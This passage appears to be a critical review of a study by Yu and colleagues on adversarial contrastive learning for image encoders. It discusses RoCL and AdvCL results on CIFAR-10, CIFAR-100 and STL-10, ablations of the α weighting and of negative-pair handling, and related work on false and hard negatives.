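Yu and colleagues added their losses to RoCL and to AdvCL, which they described in 2022 as the state of the art. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvCL to reduce the mismatch between contrastive pretraining and later classification. AdvCL adds a view that contains only an image's fine detail, and it also trains on pseudo-labels.

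All encoders are ResNet-18s. Yu and colleagues trained AdvCL for 400 epochs instead of the original 1,000, which led to severe overfitting. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for frozen encoders with a linear classifier trained on clean images, and for networks after full adversarial fine-tuning. "Both" means inferior positives and hard negatives together.

| Method | Frozen: clean | Frozen: PGD, 20 steps | Frozen: AutoAttack | Fine-tuned: PGD, 20 steps | Fine-tuned: AutoAttack |
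|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 83.84% | 38.98% | 24.11% | 50.54% | 46.69% |
| RoCL, both | 85.69% | 42.96% | 24.58% | 52.95% | 47.05% |
| AdvCL | 81.35% | 51.00% | 43.48% | 53.35% | 49.58% |
| AdvCL, inferior positives | 82.37% | 52.33% | 43.57% | 53.56% | 49.90% |
| AdvCL, hard negatives | 81.34% | 52.61% | 43.68% | 54.07% | 49.93% |
| AdvCL, both | 83.15% | 52.65% | 42.92% | 53.74% | 50.28% |

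With frozen encoders, the combined loss raises accuracy under PGD attack by 3.98 points for RoCL and 1.65 for AdvCL. After full fine-tuning, the gains are 2.41 points for RoCL and 0.39 for AdvCL. With a frozen encoder, RoCL reaches its highest clean accuracy, 87.63%, when it uses inferior positives alone, and its robust accuracy is then 41.46%.

Most of these gains disappear under AutoAttack. With frozen encoders, RoCL gains 0.47 points and AdvCL loses 0.56. When the linear classifier trains on attacked images, the combined loss lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 1.44 points for RoCL and 0.92 for AdvCL. The 3.98-point gain was measured with a test that greatly overstates RoCL's robustness, since even a longer PGD attack with restarts lowers its accuracy to 32.47%.

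The gains hold up better on CIFAR-100. With a frozen encoder and a linear classifier trained on clean images, the combined loss raises AdvCL's AutoAttack accuracy from 19.57% to 21.43%. Hard negatives alone reach 21.23%, while inferior positives reach only 19.80%. After full fine-tuning, the combined loss adds 0.60 points to AdvCL and 1.31 to RoCL.

False negatives may explain part of the difference between the datasets. With the similarities used earlier, the hardness weights raise the false negatives' share of the total weight to 55% on CIFAR-10 but only to about 10% on CIFAR-100, so favouring similar negatives is less risky on CIFAR-100. This explanation is a conjecture, and the tables give one figure per setting with no measure of variation between runs.

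Yu and colleagues also tested AdvCL's CIFAR-100 encoders against attacks that change one pixel, distort the image's shape or shift its colours. Some of the scores can't be ordinary robust accuracies. With a linear classifier, AdvCL scores 72.10% against the one-pixel attack but only 47.98% on clean images. The scores may count only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack.

### Transfer to STL-10

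To test whether the robustness carries over to another dataset, Yu and colleagues pretrained AdvCL on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and trained and tested the classifiers on STL-10. These are the robust accuracies:

| Pretraining data | Training on STL-10 | AdvCL | Inferior positives | Hard negatives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear, clean images | 37.25% | 37.30% | 38.18% | 37.00% |
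| CIFAR-10 | Linear, attacked images | 38.84% | 38.90% | 39.70% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole network, attacked images | 38.78% | 39.03% | 39.75% | 39.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear, clean images | 30.01% | 31.33% | 31.29% | 31.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear, attacked images | 32.14% | 33.15% | 33.62% | 33.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | Whole network, attacked images | 35.24% | 35.34% | 34.88% | 35.09% |

Most changes are improvements, but the largest is only 1.48 points. Combining the two methods never gives the highest robust accuracy, but it raises clean accuracy in every row, by up to 2.74 points.

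### Testing the choice of α

For the ablations, Yu and colleagues built a simpler method, CoreACL, with two clean views and one attacked view per image. They first trained it for 200 epochs with different fixed values of α. Values below 0.5 improved both clean and robust accuracy, but performance began to fall when α was below about 0.2. At α = 1, the encoder gave every image the same features.

Yu and colleagues take this collapse at α = 1 as confirmation of their diagnosis. It does show that letting clean views follow attacked ones can be destructive, and training does not collapse at the opposite extreme, α = 0. But setting α = 1 also removes the training signal that brings attacked views back to clean ones, so the comparison changes two things at once. It also provides little evidence about how much harm occurs in ordinary training, where α = 0.5 and attacked views move too.

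Longer runs of 400 epochs give more detail:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreACL, α = 0.5 | 78.90% | 50.27% | 96 |
| CoreACL, fixed lower α | 81.29% | 50.24% | 96 |
| CoreACL, changing α | 79.46% | 51.37% | 101 |
| CoreACL, both corrections | 81.19% | 51.31% | 101 |
| AdvCL | 81.35% | 51.00% | 182 |

A fixed lower α raises clean accuracy by 2.39 points but doesn't improve robust accuracy. This would be expected if a lower α mainly gives the clean loss more influence over the clean features. Tran and colleagues found a similar gain in clean accuracy when they increased the weight of the clean loss in GSA-RSL. Their change involved no asymmetry, so identity confusion isn't needed to explain the gain.

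Changing α during training adds 1.10 points of robust accuracy but only 0.56 points of clean accuracy, which makes the gain in robustness harder to explain by the clean loss alone. However, a schedule that raised α at a fixed pace, without measuring distances, might work equally well, and Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison. The clearest practical benefit is speed, since CoreACL with both corrections roughly matches AdvCL in a little more than half the time per epoch.

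### Testing the two changes to the negatives

A second ablation removes either debiasing or the hardness weights from AdvCL with hard negatives. Together with the result for plain AdvCL, it covers all four combinations. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under PGD:

| Changes to the negatives | Linear classifier, clean images | Full adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain AdvCL) | 81.35% / 51.00% | 83.67% / 53.35% |
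| Hardness weights only | 81.52% / 51.61% | 83.73% / 54.01% |
| Debiasing only | 76.93% / 50.01% | 81.74% / 52.60% |
| Both | 81.34% / 52.96% | 83.44% / 54.07% |

Removing debiasing from the full method lowers robust accuracy by 1.35 points with a frozen encoder and by 0.06 points after full fine-tuning. The first figure may be slightly too high, because it is based on a robust accuracy of 52.96% for the full method, while the main results list 52.61%, which would make the loss exactly one point.

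Yu and colleagues conclude that debiasing stops the encoder from pushing similar images apart. But debiasing without the hardness weights lowers clean accuracy by 4.42 points and robust accuracy by 0.99 points compared with plain AdvCL. Debiasing therefore seems useful mainly for keeping the hardness weights from putting too much emphasis on false negatives. These results don't show that false negatives do much harm in plain AdvCL. The drop in accuracy could also come from a correction that is too strong, as it would be when most of the positives are clean views of the anchor's own photograph.

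The hardness weights have a larger effect. Removing them from the full method lowers robust accuracy by 2.95 points with a frozen encoder and 1.47 points after fine-tuning. Most of this drop occurs because debiasing without the weights hurts robustness, since adding the weights to plain AdvCL raises robust accuracy by only 0.61 and 0.66 points, respectively.

Even these gains may not come from resolving identity confusion. In experiments on clean data by Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, harder negatives spread the features over more directions, and the hardness weights could have the same benefit under attack.

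Yu and colleagues also show that training with their losses moves negative pairs further apart and that the classes are better separated in a two-dimensional plot of RoCL's features. A loss that gives close negatives more weight should push negative pairs apart whether or not identity confusion is a problem. A more direct test would be to record how often an attacked view's nearest clean neighbour comes from a different photograph, and then lower α only for those views. If identity confusion is the problem, this should recover most of the gain. Analysing same-class and other-class neighbours separately would show which of these cases are harmful.

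### Other ways to choose pairs and attacks

*Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* changes the attack instead of the loss. It observes that maximizing the training loss often produces attacks that do little for robustness, especially when the training method uses no negatives. A targeted attack instead moves an image's features towards a chosen target. If that target is another photograph, the attack deliberately makes the view's features resemble those of the wrong photograph. Such attacks could still be useful if training moved the attacked view's features back towards those of its own photograph without moving the clean view's features towards the attacked view's.

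*Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* applies a related correction to supervised adversarial training. It aims to keep an image's features away from those of other classes and to keep the image's clean and attacked features close together. Its approach is also asymmetric, but it can use labels to identify images from other classes instead of relying on an estimate from the unlabeled population.

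Most recent work on choosing negatives concerns clean training. *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes three ways to handle suspected false negatives: removing them, turning them into positives or giving them less weight in the loss. Turning them into positives would be interesting to test under attack. If an attack moved a dog image's features close to those of another dog, the loss would no longer push the clean image away from that neighbour while pulling it towards the attacked view. However, an attack could make a cat look like a suitable positive for a dog, so the selection would probably have to use clean features.

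*Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) presents a method for finding false negatives across the dataset during training. The method could address a weakness of estimates like g, which change the negatives' total contribution without identifying which ones are false.

Other papers revise the statistical model behind debiasing. *Bayesian Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) divides the true negatives into hard and easy groups, and uses a parameter between 0.5 and 1 to set the share drawn from the hard group. At 0.5, the method doesn't favour hard negatives. This keeps the preference for hard negatives separate from the correction for false negatives, whereas the weights of Yu and colleagues increase the influence of both hard true negatives and false negatives.

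The formula for p⁻ assumes that negatives are drawn from the whole population. *Contrastive Learning with Negative Sampling Correction* (2024) questions this assumption. It considers typical contrastive learning closer to another setting in positive-unlabeled learning, where the unlabeled examples are what remains of a single dataset after some positives have been removed. For CIFAR-10, the difference is tiny if only the anchor's own image is removed, since the share of its class among the remaining training images falls from 10% to 9.998%.
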